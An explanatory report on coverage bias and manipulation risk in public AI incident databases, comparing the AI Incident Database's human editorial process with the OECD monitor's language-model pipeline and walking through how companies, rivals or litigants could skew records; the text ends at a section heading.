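# Coverage Bias and Manipulation Risk in Open AI Incident Databases

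## What AI incident databases are and how they can mislead

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident database is a public collection of records about harm in which an AI system played a part, or allegedly did. Most of the records summarise news articles. Researchers, journalists, insurers and governments use these databases to learn which harms AI causes and whether the harms are growing, partly because they have few other sources. The European Union, California and, from 2027, New York require some companies to report serious AI incidents to the authorities. But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports.

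The databases' value as evidence depends on which harms they miss and whether someone with a stake in the result could change what they show.

### From a harm to a record

The case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom police jailed for another person's crime, shows how much can happen before an incident reaches a database. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Maryland gives this account. Someone impersonated account holders at several bank branches in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the unknown suspect to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran the picture through facial recognition software and sent back the name and photograph of Williams, who had never been to Maryland.

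The bank passed the lead to detectives in three counties. Its memo to Montgomery County mentioned facial recognition software, but the material it sent to the other two counties did not, according to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*. The Montgomery detective then applied for a warrant without telling the court about the software, and wrote that he had confirmed the identification by comparing photographs. Police in Oklahoma arrested Williams on 23 June 2021. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last of the charges.

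On 14 April 2026 the ACLU sent letters of complaint to the three police departments and published an article about wrongful arrests of this kind. Williams's was the fourteenth publicly known case in the United States. The OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026) is an entry in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. A language model wrote its summary, and the entry carries the date of the news, 14 April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1476* (2026) dates from 3 May 2026, names a human editor, and cites only the ACLU's article. Its title is more careful, saying that police "allegedly" relied on the software, and it lists the incident under the date of the arrest, in 2021. A researcher who plots incidents by year will therefore find the same jailing under 2026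 in the OECD's monitor and under 2021 in the AI Incident Database. The mistaken match happened before both dates, since the warrants date from December 2019 and January 2020.

### Three databases

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the Responsible AI Collaborative created and maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID) and reviews every submission. Anyone may submit, and a small group of editors follows a written guide to decide what to publish. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. The number of separate incidents will be a little lower because editors retire duplicates.

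The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) describes itself as an "independent, open, public interest initiative". It has a wider scope than AIID, covering controversies as well as harms, and simple algorithms as well as AI. Anyone may submit here too, but the submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires an email address and a real name, and AIAAIC's own reviewers decide what to accept. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gives the latest dated count, 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. The total has probably grown considerably since.

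The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is the largest of these collections. An OECD expert group develops it, and software, including language models, selects and sorts its entries from the world's news. The public cannot yet submit entries, but a submission process is in development, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In mid-September 2026 the OECD site listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. That figure is not comparable with AIID's because it includes hazards, in which nobody has yet come to harm. Hazards made up more than a third of AIM's entries (5,312 of 14,530) when Mengesha and colleagues counted them earlier that year.

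### Incidents, hazards, reports and records

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system is alleged or found to have contributed to harm, but the exact definition varies between databases. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes "near harm", so AIID counts an incident if a caller with a cloned voice almost persuades a victim to send money before a bank employee steps in. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, so the same call would seem to fall among its hazards. AIAAIC's definition, as quoted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), covers only an event "that becomes public", so under that wording a harm that nobody hears about is not an incident and would not count as missing from the database.

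A *hazard* is a danger from an AI system that has not yet caused a recorded harm. AIID calls this an "issue", although Paeth, Atherton and colleagues wrote in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that they expected to align their term with the OECD's.

A *report* is a source document, usually a news article, that editors attach to an incident as evidence. The *incident record* is the database's own summary of the event, with a title, date, description and tags. One incident can have many reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of March 2026, an average of about four per incident. Neither number is a count of harms, because some records cover more people than others. AIID's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* page lists Williams's record,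 which covers one person, beside Incident 896, which covers at least eight. AIID's editors record that someone has publicly made an allegation, and on what evidence, but they do not rule on whether it is true.

*Open submission* means that anyone may propose a report, but others decide whether to publish it. *Open editing* means that anyone may change the published text directly, as on most pages of Wikipedia. People sometimes call both kinds of project "crowdsourced", but the difference affects how someone could manipulate them. AIID and AIAAIC have open submission only, and AIM for now has neither. Someone who wants to alter an AIID record therefore has to persuade an editor or influence the articles that the editor will read.

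Risk repositories are easy to confuse with incident databases because their names are similar. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists kinds of risk from published frameworks and contains no events. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a version with 967 risks from 43 frameworks, and *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) put the total at more than 1,600. Coincidentally, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a sister project, classifies 1,600 incidents from AIID. Even specialists mix the categories, as when *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) names the risk repository among efforts to build incident databases. A long list of risks is evidence of what experts worry about, but not of how often anything has gone wrong.

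### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through, in order, to enter a database.

| Filter | What has to happen | The Williams case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone is able to notice it | Williams knew that police had the wrong person |
| Attribution | Someone recognises the AI system's part in it | The bank named the software to one county and left it out for two |
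| Recording | Someone makes a record of the harm, and the record survives | The bank's memo survived |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The ACLU published the case in April 2026 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | AIM took it from the news; AIID added the ACLU's article 19 days later |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident | Wrongful imprisonment counts as harm in both |

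This case came closest to going unrecorded at the attribution stage. If the bank had left the software out of its memo to Montgomery County too, Williams might well have had only an ordinary mistaken arrest to complain of, and no AI incident database would have had a reason to list it.

Some harms reach incident databases far more easily than others. In Mengesha and colleagues' easy case, an American chatbot produces a shocking answer that spreads on social media, and the company issues a statement. In their hard case, a credit-scoring model penalises people who live in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

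The filters multiply, and this makes moderate differences at each stage very large by the end. An invented example shows how large. Suppose that AI systems cause 10,000 harms of a conspicuous kind and 10,000 of a quiet kind. Each filter lets through 90% of the conspicuous harms that reach it and 50% of the quiet ones. Then the share of harms that end as records is

- conspicuous harms: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.53, or 53%
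- quiet harms: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.016, or 1.6%

The database contains about 5,314 records of the first kind and 156 of the second. A reader who judged frequency by these counts would conclude that conspicuous harms were 34 times as common, although both kinds are equally common in the example.

The same arithmetic applies to changes over time. If every pass rate for the quiet harms rose from 50% to 60%, perhaps because journalists had grown more interested in AI, the number of records would roughly triple even if the number of harms stayed the same. Nobody knows the real pass rates, and they surely differ between filters, so we can't easily work out the number of harms from the number of records. If even one filter has a pass rate near zero for some category of harm, the database will contain almost no records of it.

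### Coverage bias and manipulation

*Coverage bias* is a systematic difference between the harms that occur and the harms that a database records. It can arise without anyone intending it. Atherton, who edits AIID, gives an example. Between May and July 2026 the database gained 148 incidents, and at least fifteen of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake AI videos around the Kosovo election and searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. The search filled a real gap, but Atherton warns that the resulting cluster does not measure how often such harms happen in Kosovo compared with anywhere else. Many other small countries have presumably had no such search.

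*Manipulation* is a deliberate attempt by an interested party to change what a database shows by adding, altering, contesting or flooding records. An interested party is anyone who gains or loses from a record. This includes the company named in it, but a competitor, litigant, investor or campaign group may have as much at stake. Even if the ACLU is right that the Maryland detective concealed the software, this was not manipulation, because he was trying to influence a court and had no database in mind. But his omission affected the attribution filter in the same way a manipulator's would, and if it had never been discovered, it would have left no trace in any database.

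Manipulation can therefore be hard to distinguish from coverage bias. A firm could comb the local press for accidents involving a rival's delivery robots and submit thirty of them to AIID. Even if every report were genuine and every record accurate, the cluster would look exactly like the one from Kosovo to an outsider. A company with few records is even harder to interpret, because the database looks the same whether its product is safe, journalists find the product uninteresting, or the company is good at keeping complaints private. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, above all from knowing who submitted what and on whose behalf. That information is incomplete. Of the 5,866 submissions that AIID had received when Mengesha and colleagues counted, 934 were anonymous, and Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC does not publish its contributors' details.

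### What a raw count mixes together

Suppose that a database were free of manipulation and that its filters never changed. Its totals would still not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues separate a raw count into the willingness of people to notice and report harm, the amount of use (which they call *exposure*, meaning the number of chances for harm to occur), and the frequency of harm per use. As a formula:

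records = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

In another invented case, a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a year, one in 100,000 does harm, and 5% of the harms reach a database. That makes 100 harms and 5 records. The next year there are 15 records. Three times as many people may have used the chatbot, it may have become three times as harmful, or reporters may have become three times as attentive. The chatbot could even have become safer, because the count would also triple if use grew sixfold and the rate of harm halved.

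Airlines know how far they fly, so aviation deaths can be measured against use. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, for example, cites an 81-fold fall in air deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Most AI systems have no public usage figures, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate use and harm separately before they compare years. The OECD site instead divides incidents by all news about AI and notes that this share has fallen. This reasonably adjusts for the growth of AI journalism, but not for the amount of use. Even a known amount of use does not help where reporting is voluntary and uneven. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that NASA itself says the reports in its voluntary aviation scheme cannot show how often a problem occurs in total.

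Percentages from an incident database can mislead as much as totals. Kumar and colleagues compiled 487 records about AI agents, systems that act through software tools, and found that a real party had suffered harm in 184 of them, or 38%. Of these records, 202 describe attacks and failures observed mostly in real use, and 179 of those involved harm. The other 285 come from researchers who disclosed or demonstrated a weakness, and only 5 of those involved harm. Including more research papers would have lowered the 38% without any change in how agents behaved. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the percentage reflects how the records were collected and can't be used to judge the risk of using an agent.

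If the recorded cases are real and each appears only once, their count is a *lower bound*, meaning the true total cannot be smaller. Neither condition is guaranteed. AIM, for example, sometimes splits one event into several entries. Mengesha and colleagues still judge that even a database with some double counting gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. That seems right for broad categories with hundreds of records. But when only a handful of records bear on a narrow question, two or three duplicates could push the count above the true total.

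## The AI Incident Database: many may submit, few decide

At AIID, an editor decides whether two news articles describe one incident or two. Atherton and McGregor explain how in the second version of their editorial guide, dated 1 October 2026. An invented example illustrates their rules. A company called Larkfield sells software for screening job applicants. A local newspaper reports that a hospital used the software to fill nursing posts, and that the software rejected forty qualified nurses because it marked down anyone with a career gap.

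### From submission to record

Anyone who reads the article can submit it to AIID by entering its web address, title, author, date and full text in a form. Submitters also propose a date for the incident and choose whether to file the article as an incident or an issue, but they need not give their names. An editor then searches the database for the hospital, the company and the software. If a record of the event already exists, the article becomes another report attached to it. Coverage of a later lawsuit or regulator's inquiry would be attached to the same record, because it would concern the same event.

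For a new event, the editor works through five questions:

1. Is there a specific event? The forty rejections at one hospital are specific enough, but an article about unfairness in hiring software generally would not be.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? Nobody has to know the exact model, but the source must establish that AI played a part.
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Did somebody suffer harm, or come close to it, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
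5. Is the evidence adequate? One source is enough if it supports the essential facts.

The third question leaves the most room for argument. Atherton and McGregor recommend a "but-for" test, in which editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only cause or even the main one. Larkfield's case passes easily if the hospital's recruiters never looked at applicants whom the software ranked low. But if the recruiters had always turned down nurses with career gaps and merely set the software to do the same, the nurses would have lost out anyway, and a strict reading of the test would keep the event out of the database. However, the guide counts automating an important decision as one way for AI to contribute to harm, so two careful editors could disagree about whether to include the event.

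In other cases the test gives a clear result. If a company's AI programme leaks employees' data because of an ordinary mistake with access permissions, the leak is outside AIID's scope, since the AI did not cause it. A study that found lower hiring rates for people with career gaps across many employers, but identified no particular cases, would normally be entered as an issue.

Next, the editor picks a baseline report, the source that first establishes the new record. Public primary documents, such as regulators' notices, court filings and companies' own disclosures, rank highest. Independent journalism comes second, then specialised or local sources with facts that nobody else has, and finally first-hand social media posts. If two sources are about equally good, editors should prefer the earliest one that is free to read.

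The editor also writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters. Because the newspaper's claim is unproven, the title might be "Larkfield Hiring Software Allegedly Rejected Qualified Nurses with Career Gaps at Ohio Hospital". The editor could state the finding directly if a court or regulator later found against Larkfield, but would keep "allegedly" if the company settled without admitting fault.

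Four sets of tags complete the record. Larkfield is the alleged developer, the hospital is the alleged deployer, the nurses are the harmed party, and the screening software is the implicated system. Editors usually add a general class, such as "hospitals", beside each specific name so that researchers can find similar cases. Editors are not allowed to guess, so if the article did not identify the software, they could not name Larkfield just because most hospitals in the area buy from it.

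Even with these rules, there is no obviously right way to record some cases. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether to record this as one incident or one per family, and note that it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. An editor has to decide, and the decision could change a count of incidents by thousands.

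Editors can change records after publication. They add reports as a story develops, but Atherton and McGregor tell them to rewrite the description only if new information alters the essential event, the harm or AI's role. If later reporting undermines a central claim, for instance by exposing a forged forensic report, editors should revise the record to show the uncertainty. If the evidence no longer supports any involvement of AI, they may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection. These rules are defaults, which editors may set aside when following them strictly would distort a record or make it harder to understand. Atherton and McGregor ask for a brief note when the departure affects something important, such as the date or the attribution.

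### Who submits and who decides

Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors happen to read about an incident and send in the article. Some search for incidents with keyword alerts or translation software.

Despite those numbers, the work is highly concentrated. On 18 July 2026 the AI Incident Database's *About* page credited 3,336 submissions, about 57% of the total, to Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, and 417 to Khoa Lam, who has also served as an editor. Together with anonymous submitters, they accounted for 80% of submissions. The other 121 named contributors averaged about ten each. Atherton had also contributed 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous submitters and 93 from Lam.

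The total and Atherton's share of it come from different sources, which may have different dates. Mengesha and colleagues give 1,460 incidents, which fits the spring of 2026 better than July. Both sources give exactly 934 anonymous submissions, so the counts are probably close in time. A difference in dates could not matter much, because other people would have had to send in more than 800 further submissions to bring Atherton's share below half.

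The same page lists only two incident editors, Atherton and Sean McGregor, who also wrote the guide. For most submissions, then, the person who found the article is one of the two people who decide what happens to it. The guide does not require a second editor to approve a record.

This arrangement prevents vandals from overwriting records, because only the editorial team can change published text. An editor who has handled thousands of reports will often recognise a duplicate that a newcomer would miss, and is likely to apply the threshold for harm more consistently than a hundred volunteers would. But McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that AIID still constantly refines its criteria after eight years, so the same event might have been decided differently in 2020.

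The main drawback is that the database depends on one person's reading and judgment. The cluster of incidents from Kosovo, for example, came from a single editor's search. If Atherton took a six-month break and nobody else stepped in, the number of new records would probably fall by more than half, and a researcher who did not know the reason might conclude that AI had become safer.

Atherton and McGregor are open about such problems and list five biases that affect AIID's editors:

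- automation bias, such as trusting a machine-generated summary without opening the source
- confirmation bias, or accepting weak allegations that fit what the editor already believes about a company, country or technology
- cultural bias, when an editor applies one country's ideas about privacy or harm everywhere
- availability bias, which favours incidents that are in English, famous or easy to find
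- hindsight bias, or treating a risk as obvious because a court later confirmed it

They suggest a remedy for each bias, such as searching local outlets in other languages or asking what evidence would change a classification. These habits are sensible, but they depend on editors noticing their own biases. Confirmation bias seems the hardest to correct this way, and an interested party could exploit it most easily. Someone who knew that an editor distrusted a certain company could submit reports about it with little evidence and expect lenient review.

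Unlike AIID, AIAAIC requires real names but keeps them private. This makes it easier for its staff than for AIID's to notice that a submission came from a company's employee. AIID's public leaderboard, however, helps readers notice when one person has submitted a great deal. Neither database can stop someone from submitting under a friend's name.

### A company that wants a better record

Suppose that Larkfield wants as few bad records as possible and is not scrupulous about how it gets them.

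The company's best chance of keeping the incident out of AIID comes before anyone submits a report. It could settle with the nurses on condition that they stay silent, and if no article or court filing ever appears, AIID has nothing to record. No editorial rule can prevent this, and it leaves no public trace. Companies also have an ordinary legal motive for silence, because plaintiffs could obtain their written accounts of harm in a lawsuit, as McGregor notes.

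If the story is going to come out anyway, Larkfield could publish its own account first. Company disclosures are among the primary documents that rank highest as baseline reports. They are also free to read, while a newspaper's investigation may be behind a paywall. In that case, an editor who followed the guide's preference for early, free sources would choose the company's account if the two seemed about equally good. The editor might then build the record on a text that Larkfield's lawyers had approved. Atherton and McGregor foresee part of this problem. They warn that institutions can be "self-protective about responsibility" in their own documents, and they advise editors to combine primary sources with journalism. The record also lists its reports by source, so a careful reader could see where the account came from, unless they had downloaded only the titles and tags.

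Anonymous submissions would help Larkfield less. It could submit favourable articles to attach to the nurses' record, but editors should add a report only if it brings material facts, a primary document, a formal response or a substantially different perspective. One article defending the software might qualify as a different perspective, but ten probably wouldn't. Larkfield could also submit its competitors' failures to make its own record look ordinary. If the failures were real, the editors would have no reason to refuse them.

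A cruder tactic would be to send in so much material that the editors fell behind. Five hundred submissions would equal about a twelfth of everything AIID had received by mid-2026. Such a flood would be easy to see, because the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to the queue of pending submissions and to a calendar that shows how many reports arrived each day and from whom. Anonymous submitters may also be identifiable, because under the AI Incident Database's *Privacy Policy* the site automatically logs visitors' internet addresses, though the policy does not show that anyone compares those logs with submissions.

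#### Disputing that AI caused the harm

Once the record exists, Larkfield's strongest argument is probably that the hospital's recruiters would have rejected the same nurses without the software. If the editors accepted this, the incident would fail the but-for test, and they could remove it. They would have trouble checking the claim because Larkfield has the software's logs and they do not. The best safeguard would be to require published evidence, which journalists and the nurses could challenge. The guide comes close to this by tying revisions to later reporting, but it has no procedure for a company that argues its case in private.

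One old record suggests that incidents are not automatically removed when people disagree about their cause. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 30* concerns Tesla's failure to build 2,500 Model 3 cars a week, which its title attributes to the "Poor Performance of Tesla Factory Robots". An annotator who classified the incident under a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology instead attributed the delay and financial loss to management's misallocation of resources, and found no link to the robots' performance. Both the incident and the annotator's note are still on the page.

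An editor could reasonably keep the record, since Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly blamed "excessive automation" and the record has 28 reports in all. But its title has no "allegedly", so not every old record has the cautious wording that the current guide requires. It is also unclear from this case what editors would do if the company itself asked for removal and provided supporting documents.

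#### Titles, tags and merges

Instead of asking for removal, Larkfield might propose a title about "hiring software" in general, or ask the editors to replace its name in the developer field with a class such as "hiring software developers". If the newspaper named the company, the guide supports keeping the name. A polite request could still succeed, because editors have discretion over titles and may see a shorter one as a harmless improvement.

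Changing the tag would have effects outside AIID. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses AIID's data to show which developers have the most reported incidents. Among incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers, it attributes 14% to OpenAI and 10% to Meta. The developer is unknown for almost half of all incidents. If Larkfield lost its tag, it would join that group, and probably nobody would notice.

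Anyone who suspected such a change could look for it in at least some past versions. Each record page has a "View History" link, and the project publishes snapshots of the whole database that outsiders can download and compare. An old version can show that a tag disappeared, but readers can see the reason only if an editor wrote it down.

The database also has an official way for Larkfield to give its side. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, a company named in an incident may submit a public response, either directly or after contacting the staff. In *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, Schwartz (2022) announced the form and a plan to praise companies that used it. Responses can be quite self-promotional. After a Knightscope security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a California shopping centre in 2016, the company mentioned 25,000 miles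 of driving without a reported incident in its response. AIID cites this response as an example and notes that it gave few details about preventing a repeat. Since readers can see that the company wrote it, such a response is much less worrying than a quiet change to the title.

Merges could do more lasting damage. AIID keeps a shared list of companies, people and systems, and editors merge two entries when both refer to the same thing. The software suggests pairs with similar names, but only an editor can merge entries, and the ordinary interface has no way to undo a merge. Suppose an unrelated firm called Larkfield Analytics has its own incidents in the database. If an editor mistakenly merged it with Larkfield, Larkfield could dismiss its whole list of incidents as a mix-up. The retired entry would redirect to the surviving one, so the merge would be visible, but reversing it might require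 restoring data from a backup.

Larkfield would gain more from keeping entries separate. Atherton and McGregor reasonably tell editors not to merge a parent company with its subsidiary, because they are different organisations. A company that sold its riskiest products through three subsidiaries could therefore have a short list of incidents under its own name without deceiving anyone. Editors can record the relationship between two entries, but a simple count of incidents by name would not reflect it.

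#### Lawyers and money

Larkfield could also apply legal pressure. The AI Incident Database's *利用規約*, a Japanese translation of its terms of use, bars defamatory content and lets the operator edit or remove material without notice. (The English version prevails if the two differ.) Submitters promise that their content is accurate and agree to cover the operator's legal costs if it leads to a claim. A letter from Larkfield's lawyers could therefore frighten both the submitter and the small organisation that published the record. The terms do not require AIID to disclose such a letter.

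Copyright would be a weaker tool. A copyright owner can demand that AIID take down the full text of an article it stores, but Larkfield would own only what it had written itself, such as its own account of the incident. AIID's title and description would remain, and its terms include a warning that a knowingly false copyright claim can bring penalties.

Funding is the slowest route to influence. According to the AI Incident Database, the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, provides "substantial support". The database lists several engineers from the institute and identifies McGregor as a director there. Kit Harris, a former observer on the database's board, advised the project while working as a grant adviser. An older copy of the database's site connects the grant adviser role with Longview, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on AI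 risk. None of this implies that a funder has influenced a record. But a technology company that funded the database might prefer fewer alarming records, while an organisation worried about AI might not mind more of them.

Larkfield could offer a grant and hope the editors would hesitate before publishing bad news about it. The guide has no rule that would prevent this. AIID displays its sponsors and links to its tax return, but American charities can usually omit donors' names from the public copy, so readers depend mainly on the project's own list.

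### A rival or litigant who wants a worse one

Open submission would be more useful to a competitor of Larkfield, or a lawyer suing it, than to Larkfield itself. The database is designed to accept bad news about companies, so a hostile submitter may be able to hurt a company with true reports alone.

| Move | What stands in the way | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Submit every true story about Larkfield | Only the five questions | A burst in the submissions calendar |
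| Present one event as several incidents | Editors attach reports on the same event to one record | Similar records with the same hospital and date |
| Send in unpublished cases as "variants" | The system, causes and harms must match a known incident | The cases, grouped under the original record |
| Sue, and submit the complaint | The title must keep "allegedly" | The complaint, among the record's reports |
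| Ask editors to name Larkfield where the article names nobody | Editors may name a developer only if a source does | The new tag, in the record's history |

A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as an existing incident and has similar causes and harm. According to the AI Incident Database's page for Incident 30, variants, unlike other incidents, do not need to have appeared anywhere outside the database. This helps victims whom no journalist has interviewed, but it also means that a rival could run invented applicants through Larkfield's software and submit the worst results as variants. Because variants are listed under the original incident, they would not raise the number of incidents, but they would make the record look worse.

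The lawsuit is probably the most effective move in the table. Court filings rank with regulators' notices as baseline reports, yet a complaint contains only one side's allegations. US law generally protects such allegations from defamation claims, so a complaint may go further than a newspaper would dare to. AIID's title would be cautious, and its field for developers has the word "alleged" in its name. But a count of incidents per company loses both cautions, because an unproven complaint adds as much to the total as a court's finding. The plaintiff could also cite the AIID record in the press as if it were independent support.

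The rule about splitting events also leaves room for judgment. Atherton and McGregor allow one record for a broad campaign and another for an event within it, if each is separately documented and useful to researchers. A submitter could argue that the rejection of one nurse, whose story had appeared in a national newspaper, deserved its own record in addition to the one for all forty. The editors would have to decide whether the argument was fair or an attempt to count the same harm twice, probably without knowing who the submitter was.

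These possibilities suggest that once a company has a record, outsiders can worsen it more easily than the company can improve it. Before then, the company has the advantage because it controls what outsiders learn. Such a database is therefore likely to make firms that are good at secrecy look best and those with well-organised opponents look worst.

### Undeclared interests and undetected attempts

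The guide does not require submitters or editors to declare conflicts of interest. Its nearest equivalents are two instructions. One is to consider whether a source is independent, but this concerns whoever wrote the article, who may have no connection to the submitter. The other is to enter each submitter's identity and affiliation consistently, which does not help with the 934 anonymous submissions.

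AIID publishes biographies of its board and affiliations for its most active contributors, who have included people from Google and Microsoft. It discloses that Patrick Hall, a voting board member and leading contributor of reports, is affiliated with AI risk consultancies. But the biographies can be out of date. In July 2026 the page still described Helen Toner, a former AIID board member, as a director of OpenAI, whose board she had left in November 2023. AIID could easily add a short declaration to each submission, asking whether the submitter works for, competes with or is suing anyone named in the article. Dishonest people would lie, but a false declaration would at least be evidence of intent if discovered.

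If nobody ever reported that a company had tampered with an AIID record, that would be only weak evidence that no company had tried. A flood of submissions would be hard to hide, but a settlement that keeps a story out of the news or a friendly email about a title would leave almost nothing to find. If one attempt in ten became public, the chance that five attempts would all stay hidden would be 0.9^5, or about 59%.

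A researcher could learn more by comparing successive snapshots of the database and listing every incident removed and every company name deleted from a developer field. Most of these changes would surely be routine corrections. The interesting ones would be those that favoured a named company without a new report or editor's note to explain them.

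## The OECD monitor: selection by machine from the news

At AIM, language models make most of the decisions that Atherton and McGregor make at AIID. The OECD's description of its method includes no human review of entries.

### From article to entry

Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes the events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning or facial recognition. That leaves about 1,000 events a day, which the OECD handles as follows:

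1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, checks Event Registry's summary of each event and discards those that seem to involve neither an incident nor a hazard.
2. The larger GPT-4o sorts the remaining events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.
3. The models then classify each article separately, using its text. The event takes the most common label among its articles, so an "incident" becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard.
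4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and adds tags such as country and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's rank in its own country.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it does not, AIM gains a new entry.

The OECD gives two figures for the number of entries its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* adds each day, about 10 and about 30. The actual rate in mid-2026 was probably in between. The monitor's front page listed about 16,133 entries at the end of June, and the total reached about 17,629 by mid-September, a gain of roughly 19 a day.

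Outsiders still cannot submit material to the monitor, and the OECD describes no procedure for correcting an entry. The OECD warns that it does not verify the news articles. It hopes to include court rulings and regulators' decisions later.

### How one case becomes several entries

Suppose the newspaper story about Larkfield's hiring software appears on 3 March. For four days, AIM adds further articles to the same entry. The nurses sue in May, and Larkfield settles in September. Event Registry will probably treat the lawsuit and the settlement as new events. The similarity check could still connect them to the March entry, but o3-mini would have to match a summary about a court filing to one about rejected applicants as the same harm. The OECD expects articles from outside the four-day window to be "misclassified as a separate event". Larkfield could therefore have three incidents in AIM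 and one in AIID, where editors would attach the later articles to the original record.

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. The AI Incident Database has one record of his death, with 38 reports and a description that covers events up to the settlement of his mother's lawsuit in January 2026. AIM has at least three entries: the OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024), from November 2024; *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025), from September 2025; and *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025), from three weeks later.

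The September entry also covers Adam Raine, whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death. The OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), an entry from the following April, covers him again. Two deaths therefore account for at least four entries. When Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories from 77 AIM entries about chatbots and self-harm in 2025, three individual cases remained.

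### Why general stories count as events

In January 2025 the Washington Post published an investigation of at least eight wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition errors. AIM recorded the investigation as a single incident, the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). A later entry, the OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026), combines the case of a Baltimore student whom a camera system wrongly flagged as carrying a gun with that of a Tennessee grandmother who spent months in jail. The two cases have little in common beyond appearing in the same news coverage.

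Such stories get through because the publication of an investigation is itself an event, and Event Registry can group the articles about it. The models then check whether the articles describe harm from AI, and these articles do. The OECD's definition also allows a "series of events" to count as one incident. Only the similarity check could detect that AIM already has the individual arrests, but it would be comparing a summary of eight cases with a summary of one.

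Human editors do not always avoid this problem. The AI Incident Database also has a record that draws on the Post's investigation, but that record lists several of the arrests with their dates, so a researcher can at least check for overlap. AIM's short summary gives only the number of people.

### Mistakes by the models

Some of the sixteen newest entries on AIM's front page at the end of June 2026 were odd choices. Eight were hazards, and three of those were systems meant to prevent harm: cameras that alert lifeguards in German swimming pools, a disaster map for a South Korean city, and a forest-fire app by Mexican students. The model's output classed the app as a hazard because it "could plausibly lead to preventing an AI Incident", which reverses the OECD's definition of a hazard as something that could plausibly cause one. Of the eight incidents, two were studies and one was a general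 story about social media and teenage deaths. Sixteen entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but a model is likely to repeat a mistake like misreading a definition.

The steps can also contradict each other. The summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) mentions three wrongful arrests. But the model's explanation of its label mentions only "potential privacy and surveillance harms" and finds no direct or indirect harm. This may be because different models write the summary and choose the label.

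The OECD's description of the current method gives no accuracy scores. For the classifier AIM used before November 2024, the OECD's *Event Registry data* reports 89% precision (89% of the items it flagged were real incidents) and 90% recall (it found 90% of the real incidents). The classifier identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time.

Even the better scores may not carry over to daily use. Real incidents made up 72% of the test examples (245 of 339), but only 1% to 3% of the AI events that AIM processes now become entries. With so many harmless events, a model that wrongly admitted one in 200 of them would add about five false entries a day, compared with a daily total of 10 to 30. The OECD's models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But replacing them would make entries from before and after the change harder to compare.

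### What the trends can show

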